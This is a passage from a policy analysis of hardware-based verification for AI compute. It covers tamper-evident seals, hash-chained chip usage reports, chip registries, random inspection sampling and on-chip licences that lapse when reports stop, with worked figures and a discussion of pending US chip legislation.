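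Revoking every certificate is a poor response to a flaw shared across chips, because it would also stop honest operators from reporting. If new firmware can fix the flaw, each chip can derive a new key from that firmware, and the regulator can reject the old keys after a set date. The first correctly reported counter readings after the update would then reveal work that an operator had hidden, unless the flaw had also let the operator change the counter.

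If firmware can't fix the flaw, the regulator must either reject the whole model line or accept its reports as weaker evidence, backed by more inspections and outside power measurements. The problem would shrink as operators replaced the chips. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years, or that a new generation replaces them every two. They also suggest varying the design of key components so that one attack works on only a fraction of chips, which is harder while one company supplies most of the market.

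### Tamper evidence and inspection

Ansari argues that governments don't need tamper-proof chips and would do better to follow the standard used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't make diversion impossible, so they try to ensure that it would leave evidence. Similarly, a state might open and alter a few AI chips in a laboratory, but secretly altering thousands would be extremely difficult.

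Petrie and Aarne reach a similar conclusion for schemes that only verify past use. Inspectors could adapt the seals and cameras they already use for nuclear material, and most data centres have cameras. A sealed enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so it would be quicker to build, and a false alarm would require a visit instead of destroying a key. Some Cold War seals could apparently be broken without detection, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could break the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

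The claim that physical attacks don't scale is plausible for attacks that require delicate laboratory work, but less certain for simpler ones. O'Gara and colleagues cite 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming graphics cards for data centres. If an attack needed only a soldering iron and some training, a factory could repeat it thousands of times. Seals would still help, because the workers would have to break them.

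The comparison with nuclear material also has a weak point, because copying a key leaves nothing missing. If someone steals uranium, an inspector can measure the shortfall, but evidence of a copied key has to come from a broken seal or from a counter that doesn't match the reports. The IAEA doesn't depend on seals alone either. Ansari lists material accounting, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images among its methods.

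Ordinary repairs would break many seals. If one chip in twenty needs work each year, an operator with 10,000 individually sealed chips would break about 500 seals a year, or nearly ten a week. An inspector couldn't attend every repair, and an operator could use a repair as cover for an attack. The operator might have to send each opened unit to an independent workshop, or film the repair and keep the unit out of service until someone had tested and resealed it. Leaving fans and power supplies outside the seal would reduce the number of seals broken.

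Seals also can't reveal a weakness that was in the chip when it arrived. Ansari considers this supply-chain attack the more serious threat from states, since one hidden change during design or manufacturing could affect an entire production run. Data centre inspections would have to be combined with the factory audits and tests of random chips described earlier.

With those additions, tamper evidence is probably a good enough standard for a domestic usage-reporting law, because the operator fears discovery, the regulator can enter the site, and a fine is still useful after the tampering has happened. Tamper evidence could also work between rival states that both want to preserve an agreement, if each lets the other's inspectors in often enough.

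Seals and inspections are not sufficient against an openly hostile operator, who could expel the inspectors and break the seals. For agreements that restrict a chip's future use, Petrie and Aarne would use enclosures that respond to tampering by disabling the chip. Even with a cooperative host, the interval between inspections matters. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example could pass the European threshold in 29 days, so a regulator who inspected every three months might not find the broken seals until two months after the training run ended.

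## Detecting withheld reports and unregistered chips

Suppose an operator's 10,000 chips run for 289 days and do 10^26 operations, as in the earlier calculation. They sign about 413,000 weekly reports. If the operator deletes a tenth of these reports, the regulator receives only genuine reports, but they add up to about 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold in California's law.

The operator could remove that tenth by deleting about four reports from every chip, or every report from 1,000 of the chips. It could also have kept 1,000 chips out of the chip registry from the start, so that the regulator never expected reports from them. Deleting a few reports from every chip is the easiest method to detect, because the regulator can tell what is missing from the reports that do arrive.

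### Gaps in one chip's record

The usage report described earlier already has a weekly sequence number and two readings from a monotonic counter, which shows the chip's lifetime total. The report could also include a hash of the previous report, which would link a chip's reports into a chain. Suppose chip 4471 signs four reports and the operator deletes number 14:

| Sequence number | Opening reading | Closing reading | Link to previous report | Reaches the regulator? |
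|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.6 × 10^21 | Hash of report 11 | Yes |
| 13 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 3.9 × 10^21 | Hash of report 12 | Yes |
| 14 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 4.2 × 10^21 | Hash of report 13 | No |
| 15 | 4.2 × 10^21 | 4.5 × 10^21 | Hash of report 14 | Yes |

The regulator can detect the deletion when it receives report 15, because the last report it received was number 13. Report 15's opening reading is 3.0 × 10^20 operations above report 13's closing reading, so the missing report covered that much work. The regulator can add this work to the operator's total without seeing report 14.

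The regulator may still want to see report 14, for example to find out which firmware the chip ran that week. If the operator later claims to have found the file, the regulator can hash it and compare the result with the hash of report 14 in report 15. This check matters if a firmware bug let the operator obtain two signed versions of report 14, because only the version that the chip linked to would match.

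Deleting four reports from every chip therefore hides no work, as long as each chip reports again afterwards. The regulator could calculate a chip's total from its first and last readings alone. Weekly reports are still useful because they show when the chip did the work and limit how much work goes unrecorded if the chip stops reporting.

All this works only if the operator cannot return the counters to earlier values. If it could restore the chip's memory to its state at the end of week 13, the chip would sign a new report 14 and the gap would disappear. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning one fuse for each step of a count, because a burned fuse cannot be restored. This would work for the sequence number, since a chip that reports weekly for three years needs only 156 fuses, but the count of operations rises far too fast.

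For counts that rise quickly, O'Gara and colleagues prefer regular saves backed by the capacitor mentioned earlier. They also describe rounding the count up each time the chip starts, which needs no capacitor, but they consider this unsuitable for an exact count of operations. It might still work for an approximate count. If a chip saved its total hourly, it could add an hour's work at full speed (about 3.6 × 10^18 operations for an H100) at every start. An operator would then gain nothing by cutting the power just before each save. If an honest operator restarted chip 4471 once a week, its count would rise about 1% too fast.

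None of these measures helps if chip 4471 never reports again after week 13. The regulator holds 13 reports with consistent numbers, hashes and readings, just as it would if the chip had died at the end of that week. It can tell that report 14 is overdue only from the date.

### Numbered records in German cash registers

German shops already have to produce numbered, signed till records on their own machines. A shopkeeper can save tax by deleting cash sales, much as an AI operator might avoid regulation by deleting usage reports. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Schutz vor Manipulationen an digitalen Grundaufzeichnungen* (2016), the government bill that proposed the rules, justifies them on the grounds that people could delete or change digital till records unnoticed.

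The remedy is a security device attached to the till. According to BSI, Germany's federal information security office, it consists of a security module, a storage medium and a digital interface. When a cashier begins a sale, the till must immediately open a transaction, and the module gives it the next number. The finance ministry's cash register ordinance, *Kassensicherungsverordnung* (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2024), requires the numbering to make gaps recognisable. The module also sets the start and end times and a check value that protects the record from later changes. A checklist for businesses, Steuerprofis' *Erfüllt Ihr elektronisches Kassensystem diese 10 Anforderungen* (2024), adds that the till must store its records in a linked sequence.

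The numbering covers cancelled sales, unfinished orders and practice entries by trainees as well as completed sales, according to the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Neufassung des Anwendungserlasses zu § 146a AO* (2023), which tells tax offices how to apply the law. A cashier therefore can't remove a sale from the record by cancelling it. Similarly, an AI chip should assign a report number to every week, including weeks when it did no work or the operator interrupted the report.

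Customers' receipts provide a further check on shops, because each receipt must show the transaction number and a running count of the module's signatures. A tax inspector could buy a coffee, keep the receipt and later look for the sale in the shop's records. When an operator trains its own model, no customer gets a receipt. The nearest equivalent would be a record kept by other chips that exchanged data with the missing one.

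The German rules let a shopkeeper keep using a till after its security device fails, until someone fixes the fault. The shopkeeper must document when and why the device failed, and receipts must show the failure, for instance by lacking a transaction number. The same leniency would be risky for AI chips, because an operator could declare its meters broken and finish a training run before anyone repaired them. A chip whose meter has failed should probably be taken out of service, even if it can still compute.

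A gap in a till's record doesn't prove fraud. According to a handbook from the tax publisher NWB, when an auditor finds transactions out of order or a certificate that fails its check, the real work of searching for causes has often only just begun. An AI regulator would also need staff to search for the causes of irregularities in chip reports.

The German system also can't number a sale that is never entered in the till. According to a leaflet from IHK, a chamber of industry and commerce, the law did not require businesses to have a cash register, and they could use an open cash drawer if they recorded their takings in full. An unregistered chip would similarly operate outside the system of numbered records. The German rules are therefore good evidence that ordinary businesses can operate numbered, signed records, but much weaker evidence that such records stop people from hiding income.

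### Chips that stop reporting

If the operator deletes every report from 1,000 registered chips, the regulator can identify those chips by comparing the registry with the reports it has received. This requires a reporting deadline. If each report is due three days after the week ends, the regulator would have a list of 1,000 overdue chips four days after the end of the first week.

Usually, most chips on such a list will be overdue for an innocent reason, such as a network fault, a server under repair or a move between buildings. The regulator can wait for these chips to report again, because their lifetime totals will include any work they did in the meantime. If a network fault cuts a chip off for two weeks, its total will cover those weeks when it reconnects, and a chip that spent three months in a warehouse will come back with the same total it had when it left. But the regulator should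 stop waiting well before the overdue chips could complete a large training run.

After that, the regulator could assume the worst. O'Gara and colleagues suggest this for location checks, where a slow reply leaves open the possibility that a chip is in a forbidden country. For usage, it would mean counting every silent chip as if it had run at full speed. At the H100's weekly peak of 6.0 × 10^20 operations, the 1,000 silent chips would add

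1,000 × 41.3 × 6.0 × 10^20 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25

operations over the 289 days. The operator's total would be 1.15 × 10^26, which is higher than the true figure, so it would have done better to send the reports. This rule needs no new hardware, unlike chips that shut down when their reports stop. But it would overcharge an honest operator for every dead chip until the operator could show that the chip was dead.

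**Claims that a chip has failed.** O'Gara and colleagues note that AI chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators need to replace them regularly. If 5% of chips fail each year, as assumed earlier, an operator with 10,000 chips should lose about 400 in 289 days. That number would typically vary by only about 20 by chance, so a regulator would notice a claim of 1,000 failures but not one of 420.

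The weak point is that the regulator will know the failure rate only roughly. If the true rate were 3% and the operator persuaded the regulator that it was 5%, the operator could report about 160 working chips as dead. To prevent this, the regulator could require the operator to hand over each failed chip, so that an outside engineer could check its serial number and confirm that it no longer works. The engineer may be unable to read a dead chip's counter, but with weekly reports, at most about a week of work would be missing.

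Operators can't hand over chips that have been lost or destroyed beyond recognition. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking compliance with rules on AI training by inspecting chips. Shavit expects that operators will rarely lose many chips at once or have them destroyed beyond recognition, and says the authorities should investigate whether the operator is lying when this happens. A reported warehouse fire that destroyed 1,000 chips would warrant such an investigation.

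**Air-gapped sites.** Some data centres have no connection to outside networks, to protect their models from theft. O'Gara and colleagues say that many frontier developers are moving towards such sites, and that monitoring systems should accommodate these sites where possible. Shavit suggests that chips there could keep their records in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, for an inspector to read later.

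Usage reports are small enough to carry off the site by hand. Three months of weekly reports from 10,000 chips, at 300 bytes each, take up about 39 megabytes. The chain of hashes and the lifetime totals would show whether anyone had removed a report on the way. The main drawback is delay, so weekly deliveries would be better than quarterly ones. The site's security staff might object to anyone bringing storage devices in, but only the verifier's random number has to go in, and it is short enough to type.

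### Chips outside the registry

An unregistered chip has no reporting deadline, so the regulator can't discover it through a missed report and has to learn about it from another source.

Production records are the most direct source of evidence about unregistered chips. Shavit proposes a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting at the factory. Efficient training needs chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make them. He therefore thinks inspectors could count the plants' output, for instance by filming key machines continuously. The plants send finished wafers to a larger number of companies for cutting and packaging, so each transfer needs a record. If chips go missing, the last recorded holder must account for them.

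The regulator or an international group could then check that the numbers balance:

chips made = chips in use + chips in stock + chips destroyed + chips unaccounted for.

Suppose a foundry produces 80,000 working chips. The registry lists 71,000 in use, 6,500 in warehouses or in transit and 1,500 destroyed. That leaves 1,000 unaccounted for, and their serial numbers can be used to look up who last held them. They are only 1.25% of production, but at chip 4471's speed they would together pass the European threshold in about 33 weeks, so the count has to be nearly exact. It also has to stay accurate when chips are resold, even though the last recorded holder may be a shell company of the kind smugglers set up and abandon.

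Chips sold before the directory began are harder to deal with. Shavit wrote in 2023 that customers had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to find them all. He accepts that, because of these chips, monitoring could reliably detect only training runs above a certain size. Consumer graphics cards might raise that minimum size if developers learned to train large models on them efficiently. Shavit suggests that governments could then regulate the high-capacity network switches that connect the cards.

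#### Cluster configuration

Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so a hidden chip leaves traces on the registered chips it works with. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a regulator needs to know which chips a cluster contained and how the operator connected them, because the operator could otherwise report selectively.

Operators already have software that maps these connections, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on it without giving operators an easy way to tamper. The network equipment could supply the evidence instead. However, each network card or switch has information only about the devices connected directly to it, and a data centre may use equipment from several suppliers, so someone would have to assemble the map from many partial records.

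Each chip's usage report could also list the other chips it exchanged data with. In one design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. They discuss this mainly as a way to limit cluster size, but it would also let chips identify their partners in their reports. If chip 4471 listed chip 4472 and no report from 4472 had arrived, the regulator would know that 4472 was probably running. The logs that Petrie and Aarne propose for totalling the work behind a model would also help reveal missing reports, because they contain an entry for every chip that contributed.

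Current chips only partly support this. The H100 has hardware to encrypt its traffic with the rest of the server, but it would probably need more hardware to protect its fast direct links to other GPUs. Occasional identity challenges at random times would be a cheaper substitute, though O'Gara and colleagues expect them to be less secure.

An operator could also avoid the checked links by routing data through the server's main processor, though this would be somewhat slower. Or it could present its chips as two separate clusters and tamper with a few of them to secretly carry training updates between the two. This would make cheating easier, because the operator would need to compromise only those few chips. Hidden chips that did a separate job, such as generating synthetic training data, would not need to exchange data with the registered chips during the run.

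#### Power, heat and network traffic

Hidden chips still use electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them running at full power use about 16,800 kilowatt-hours a day. For comparison, Ansari cites about 3,600 a day for training BLOOM, an open language model. If 1,000 hidden chips shared a site with 9,000 registered ones, the site's chips would use 11% more electricity than the registered ones could account for. The cooling system's electricity use could change by about as much, so the regulator would want a separate meter for the servers.

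The operator could instead put the hidden chips in another building. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But 1,000 chips give off only about 0.7 megawatts, so a site that size would presumably be hard to pick out among factories. Infrared imaging is better suited to finding the very large site that a frontier training run would need if the operator kept it in one place.

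If an operator splits a training run across several sites, the sites have to exchange data, and heavy traffic between a registered data centre and an unknown building would be suspicious. But researchers are developing training methods that need less communication. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if these methods become good enough, regulators may struggle to tell how many chips are working together. Network evidence would then be least useful for detecting operators who spread their chips across the most sites.

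A cloud provider's billing records may reveal extra chips that the operator rents, but not chips that it owns. A regulator that suspects the operator owns extra chips has to send someone to look for them.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspecting a random sample of chips can be enough, and is faster than inspecting every one. In Shavit's scheme, each chip would save a fingerprint, at random moments, of the model weights in its memory. An inspector would later examine randomly chosen chips, and the operator would have to produce training records that explained each fingerprint. The inspector needs to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run to expose that run.

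The same reasoning applies to usage reports. Suppose that K of an operator's N registered chips are suspect, meaning that an inspection would show something wrong with them. A chip's counter might disagree with its last report, a supposedly dead chip might turn out to work, or the seals might be broken. The probability that n random inspections miss all the suspect chips is

(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with n factors in total.

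If 100 of 10,000 chips are suspect, the inspector needs 294 inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1,000 are suspect, 29 inspections are enough. These figures assume that the inspector never picks the same chip twice. Shavit's simpler version of the calculation allows repeats, which would raise the 294 to 299.

The number of inspections needed is roughly three divided by the share of chips that are suspect, and it hardly depends on the operator's size. To hide a tenth of its work, an operator has to falsify the counts of about a tenth of its chips, or more if it lowers each count only partly, so about 30 inspections will probably catch it. An operator that falsifies the counts of only 1% of its chips is much harder to catch, but it hides only about 1% of its work.

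These figures rest on some demanding assumptions:

- The inspector chooses at random, and the operator can't predict the choice.
- The operator can't repair, swap or reset a chip between the choice and the inspection.
- An inspection always recognises a suspect chip. If it did so only half the time, finding at least one of 100 would take about 590 inspections instead of 294.
- The operator produces every chip the inspector asks for, or the inspector treats a missing chip as suspect.

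Under Shavit's proposal, the inspector first checks the serial number to confirm that this is the right chip and that the operator hasn't secretly resold it. The inspector then reads the chip's records and looks for physical tampering. An operator that didn't want inspectors in its data centre could remove any storage that held sensitive data and send the chips to a neutral site.

His full calculation starts from the size of the run instead of an assumed number of suspect chips. The number of inspections needed in each monitoring period is

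s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q × w) × (T_m / T).

Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, T is the length of the run, and T_m is the length of a monitoring period. The variable q is the share of the operator's chips that the run must have used, calculated as if each chip ran at full speed, and w is the probability that a chip used in the run saved at least one fingerprint during the period. If chips save a fingerprint every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, w is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%.

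Shavit considers an operator with 100,000 H100s and a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Spread over a year, the run needs at least 4,030 of the chips, and about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching it. A run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations needs only 314 chips, so the same chance would require 771 inspections a year. The 90% chance applies only to runs at least twice as large as the legal limit. A fingerprint from before a run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there.

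These calculations would not hold if several operators each lent a few chips to a shared run. Shavit proposes sampling all of them as if they were one large operator, which takes many more inspections. His example assumes a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The comparison makes the plan look feasible, but it depends on the assumed pace of inspection, which nobody seems to have tested in a working data centre.

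Sample inspections depend on a complete list of chips, because undeclared chips are never in the sample. If an operator keeps 1,000 unregistered chips, an inspector could examine all 10,000 registered ones and find nothing wrong.

Inspectors should therefore also pick machines in the data centre and look up their serial numbers in the registry. If 1,000 unregistered chips were mixed in with the 10,000 registered ones, checking about 32 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding an unregistered one. If the operator kept the unregistered chips in an undeclared building, inspectors would first have to find it.

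## Licences that lapse when reports stop

Inspections, meter readings and missed deadlines can reveal that a chip has stopped reporting, but the chip keeps working while the regulator looks for it. Under a licensing scheme, each chip would hold a limited allowance of work. After using it up, the chip would halt or slow down until it received a licence, a short signed file that grants it more. The regulator would issue the licence only after receiving the chip's usage report. CNAS proposed similar "operating licences" in 2024, partly for chips whose users refuse to take part in a legally required verification process, which would include operators that delete their usage reports.

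### Exchanging reports for work

One round of the exchange for chip 4471 would run as follows:

1. A meter on the chip subtracts from the allowance as the chip works.
2. At the end of the week, the chip signs its usage report and generates a new random number.
3. The operator sends both to the regulator, which runs the six checks described earlier.
4. If the report passes, the regulator signs a licence containing the chip's identity, the chip's random number and an amount of work.
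5. The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which the maker has stored where nobody can change it, and adds the amount to its allowance.

The signature stops the operator from writing its own licences, the chip's identity stops it from using one chip's licence on another, and the random number stops it from using the same licence twice. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which the regulator numbers the licences and the chip rejects old numbers.

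If no licence arrives, the chip keeps running until its allowance reaches zero and then stops. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this a deadman's switch. He prefers it to an "off" command because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The switch also discourages operators from deleting a chip's reports, because they would soon lose the use of the chip.

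### A 30-day allowance

Suppose the regulator tops up each chip every week to an allowance worth 30 days at an H100's 16-bit peak:

989 × 10^12 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations.

This is the most work that chip 4471 can do after its last report. In the earlier example, an operator hid 10^25 operations over 289 days by deleting every report from 1,000 of its chips. With licences, the operator could hide at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations on those chips. At the same speed, the chips would reach that limit and stop after 74 days.

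But if the operator silenced all 10,000 of its chips, the chips could do 2.6 × 10^25 operations before stopping, more than twice the European threshold. To keep hidden work below a limit L, the regulator can give each of an operator's N chips an allowance of at most L/N. For 10,000 chips and a limit of 10^25, that is 10^21 operations per chip, or just under 12 days at full speed. For 100,000 chips, the allowance lasts 28 hours.

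A smaller allowance leaves less time to repair the regulator's own systems. If its licence server fails just before chip 4471 is due to renew, the chip has already used a week's work and has 23 days left at full speed. In general,

longest safe outage = allowance − time between reports.

With a 12-day allowance and weekly reports, honest operators would start losing chips after about five days. Daily reports would extend this to nearly 11 days without letting anyone hide more work, but would reveal more about the operator's business. With 100,000 chips and a 28-hour allowance, the chips would have to report hourly to give the regulator about a day for repairs.

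These times also depend on what the meter counts. An allowance of operations lasts twice as long on a chip doing half as many operations per second. According to O'Gara and colleagues, Petrie recommended in 2024 counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are relatively easy to track and harder to tamper with. A 30-day allowance of cycles runs out after about 30 days of running time, even if the chip was mostly waiting for data. Counting cycles would reduce the hidden work in the example to about 10^24 operations, but honest operators would use up allowance while their chips were idle.

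### Cheats that remain

An operator that had copied chip 4471's device key could use a laptop to report 1.0 × 10^20 operations a week while the chip did 3.0 × 10^20. The regulator should answer each valid report by granting only as much new work as the operator reported, because a full new allowance each time would let the fraud work. Under this rule, the chip's meter would still subtract the true figure, so the allowance would shrink by 2.0 × 10^20 a week and run out after about 13 weeks. By then, the operator would have hidden one full allowance, the same amount it could have hidden by sending no reports.

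The regulator can therefore treat the licences it has issued as an upper limit on a chip's work, even if it doubts the reports. This limit holds only if the chip keeps its remaining allowance when the power goes off. In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance returns to zero at every start, so the regulator would have to grant a full allowance each time. An operator with a copied key could use most of an allowance, restart the chip, falsely report little work and receive another.

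The operator could also attack the licence check. A chip that ran without a licence would not need to send reports, and the regulator might assume that it had stopped running. Licensing could therefore make the regulator less suspicious of silent chips, which it would still need to inspect.

Chips built without the feature would also keep working. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had the feature from a certain date, older chips would provide half of all computing power after ten months and about 6% after 40. An operator that already owned enough older chips could still train a large model on them.

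A firmware update might bring some existing chips into the scheme. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie estimated that existing AI chips could support licences within a year if they had certain fairly common security features. An operator that planned to hide work would presumably decline the update. CNAS suggests putting early versions on chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion, which the maker could do before shipping.

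### RAND's scheme and Petrie's security blocks

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed licensing for AI chips in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, divide the scheme into a licence, a meter and a "throttling action" that restricts an unlicensed chip. The meter could track energy, arithmetic, memory traffic or a combination of these. The throttling action could stop the chip, slow it down or limit a single function. According to Ansari, the RAND researchers noted that the design could start from the H100's existing performance counters and add logic to enforce a maximum set by the licence.

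A scheme with one meter and one licence check gives an attacker a single target. In Petrie's 2025 design, each of the thousands of small counting blocks mentioned earlier, which he calls security blocks, checks licences for itself.

| | RAND's scheme | Petrie's firmware design (2024) | Petrie's security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the check | Several options | Firmware | Thousands of circuits across the chip |
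| What the licence grants | Work, measured in one of several ways | Clock cycles | Operations, counted by each block |
| Effect of having no licence | Stopped or slowed | Disabled | Each block stops its part of the chip's work |
| Existing chips | Perhaps, using their counters | Yes, if they have the right security features | No |

Each block does a simple job that the chip can't work without, such as routing data left or right depending on the first digit of an address. When its allowance runs out, the block stops routing and calculations that depend on it go wrong. To use the chip without licences, an attacker would have to disable the checks in most of the blocks without damaging the routing circuits beside them.

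The checks take up little space on the chip. A compact circuit for verifying signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and a random number generator needs fewer than 100. At four transistors per gate, Petrie estimates that a whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 4 × 10^8 transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's total.

Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret, billion-dollar private project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could try to disrupt the checks with sudden voltage changes or lasers, but it would have to succeed against thousands of separate circuits. Editing the circuits with an ion beam would also be hard, because the smallest features on advanced chips are too fine for most such tools to resolve. Petrie treats open attacks on the chips by a state as a more ambitious case. Ansari adds that the blocks are physically exposed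 across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

Petrie would mix in other kinds of block in case the cryptography has a flaw. One of these uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and the regulator has a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random and the regulator must supply the bits stored there. After 100 licences, an attacker may have seen half the secret, and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits. Petrie estimates that this would take a year at one guess a second. That estimate is too long if the block picks new positions after each wrong guess, because some selections contain fewer unknown bits. The average chance of success is then 0.75^50 per guess, or about one in 1.8 million, so at two seconds per attempt the attacker would need about 41 days.

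### What exists today

Related features are already on the market. O'Gara and colleagues describe secure boot as an extreme form of throttling, since a chip with unapproved firmware won't start. Under Intel On Demand, customers must buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. Chips can therefore check licences in ordinary commercial use, but Intel did not design this system to stop an owner from hiding how much work a chip has done.

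The schemes that would limit an AI chip's total work exist only as designs. In April 2026, Ansari cited an earlier assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Petrie describes his blocks only on paper, although engineers have designed compact versions of the main circuits. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how an operator could get round the throttling that current chips allow.

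### Losing the licence key

The regulator would sign licences with a private key. In Petrie's design, a thief who stole this key could issue unlimited licences and keep chips running without reports. Critics worry that a thief could also halt many data centres, but the stolen key could not be used to switch a chip off, because the blocks recognise no "off" command.

Numbered licences are more vulnerable. O'Gara and colleagues propose that a chip reject any licence with a lower number than the last one it used. Someone with the stolen key could sign a licence with a tiny allowance and the highest possible number. Any chip that received it would reject every later licence from the regulator and soon stop when the allowance ran out. The thief would first have to get the licence onto the chips, perhaps by breaking into the operator's network. Chips could prevent this attack by accepting only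 the next number in order, or licences could use the chip's random number instead.

The regulator also couldn't replace a stolen private key, because Petrie's design builds the matching public key permanently into the circuits so that nobody can substitute another. He suggests using a different key for each batch of chips to limit the damage from a theft.

Destroying every copy of the key would be worse for operators, because no chip could ever receive another licence. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. Each backup gives a thief another target, so he would also require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone could use the key.

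### Who could refuse a licence

A government that issued licences could withhold them from a company it disliked, or threaten to stop a foreign country's data centres during a trade dispute. Some supporters of licensing want this power to exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licences as a "controllable pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt large-scale AI development even after customers had installed the chips. Foreign buyers may therefore suspect that an exporting government would use licences to do more than collect reports.

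*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises a similar concern about an early draft of the Chip Security Act. Under that draft, measures such as slowing chips down would wait until after a feasibility study. CSIS still warned that badly calibrated rules could erode the trust that US dominance in semiconductors depends on.

Joint approval would make coercion harder, but a rule that suits certificates may not suit licences. Existing chips keep working if the holders of a shared key fail to sign a certificate, but eventually stop if the holders fail to sign a licence. Under a three-of-five rule, any three holders could stop the chips by not signing. Under a two-of-five rule, it would take four. If each holder was independently unavailable 10% of the time, too few could sign about 0.9% of the time under the three-of-five rule and 0.05% under the two-of-five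 rule.

The drawback is that two lenient holders could renew licences for an operator that had sent no reports. A country that can renew its own chips' licences without anyone's consent is safe from coercion, but it can also excuse its own companies from reporting. A neutral holder could help if each renewal needed both its signature and one from either government.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would give the decision to the people affected. Their theoretical model concerns AI agents already in use rather than chip reports. Supporters and opponents of an agent contribute a special currency, and each side's strength is

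(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²,

where each c is one person's contribution. Five supporters who give 4 units each have a strength of 100, while one opponent who gives 36 has a strength of 36, so broad support outweighs one person's wealth. The agent gets a signed licence for a limited amount of computing if its net support is high enough. It needs more support to start than to continue, which prevents small changes in opinion from repeatedly switching it on and off.

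Voting on whether a usage report had arrived would let opinions about the operator influence a question of fact. Clear rules would limit coercion better. They would require the regulator to renew the licence whenever a report passed its checks, and to get a court order before refusing for any reason other than a missing or failed report. These rules would bind the regulator only as far as its own courts enforced them, so a foreign buyer would still want a share of the key.

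### Outages, grace periods and slower chips

Failed renewals would sometimes interrupt honest work. If each weekly renewal had a one in 100,000 chance of failing, at least one of 10,000 chips would fail to renew in about 10% of weeks. One stopped chip can hold up a training run that depends on all of them. With a 30-day allowance, the operator would have 23 days to try again. Permanent faults are harder to deal with. If one security block in a million were defective, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a defective one. Petrie expects chipmakers to control such faults with the methods they already use for other circuits.

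Restarts are a more awkward problem for his design, because they leave the allowance at zero. If a site lost power while the regulator's server was down, none of its chips could resume work until the server was back. Numbered licences would let the operator keep a few spares for emergencies, though each spare would let the operator hide more work. The regulator can't prepare spares for Petrie's blocks, because each licence has to match a random number that the block generates after it starts.

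If the connection breaks, Petrie suggests using satellite links or carrying the data on a storage device. He estimates that the random numbers take up about 10 kilobytes per chip, but one 128-bit number for each of 10,000 blocks would take up 160 kilobytes. For 10,000 chips, each renewal would require 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 3 megabytes for a week's usage reports. Security staff at a site with no outside connections might object, because they could not easily tell random numbers from encrypted stolen data.

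A grace period would let chips keep running after their allowance ran out. Dishonest operators would count on it too, so a week's grace has the same effect as adding a week to the allowance. It would be better for the regulator to use a backup server and a second team to extend everyone's licences when its own service was at fault.

Slowing an unlicensed chip would do less harm than stopping it. If the chip ran at 1% of its normal speed, an engineer could still test it and save the model in its memory, but 10,000 such chips would need about eight years to reach the European threshold instead of 29 days. Alternatively, the chip could keep its full speed and have only its links to other chips restricted. It could still answer users' questions with a small model, but it would be of little use in a large training run. This would suit a hospital or bank that depended on the chips, although hidden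 chips could still generate training data.

### Foster's licensing bill

The Chip Security Act would not require any of this. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would propose stricter legislation in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). His proposal would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, points out that the existing bill could show where a diverted chip was but not disable it.

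Foster also said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Even if it is accurate, it concerns tracking, so it is not evidence that Nvidia could build a licence check that withstands an owner's attacks.

Press accounts differ on when the check happens. Newsroom America describes a check before the chip connects, while ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports that the chip needs an active licence to run at all. If the bill required a check only before connection, a smuggler could avoid it by keeping the chips offline.

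Nvidia would probably oppose the bill. Eastland reports that in 2025 the company led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that removed another chip measure from the annual defence bill. Congress has since become more hostile to Nvidia, which may help Foster.

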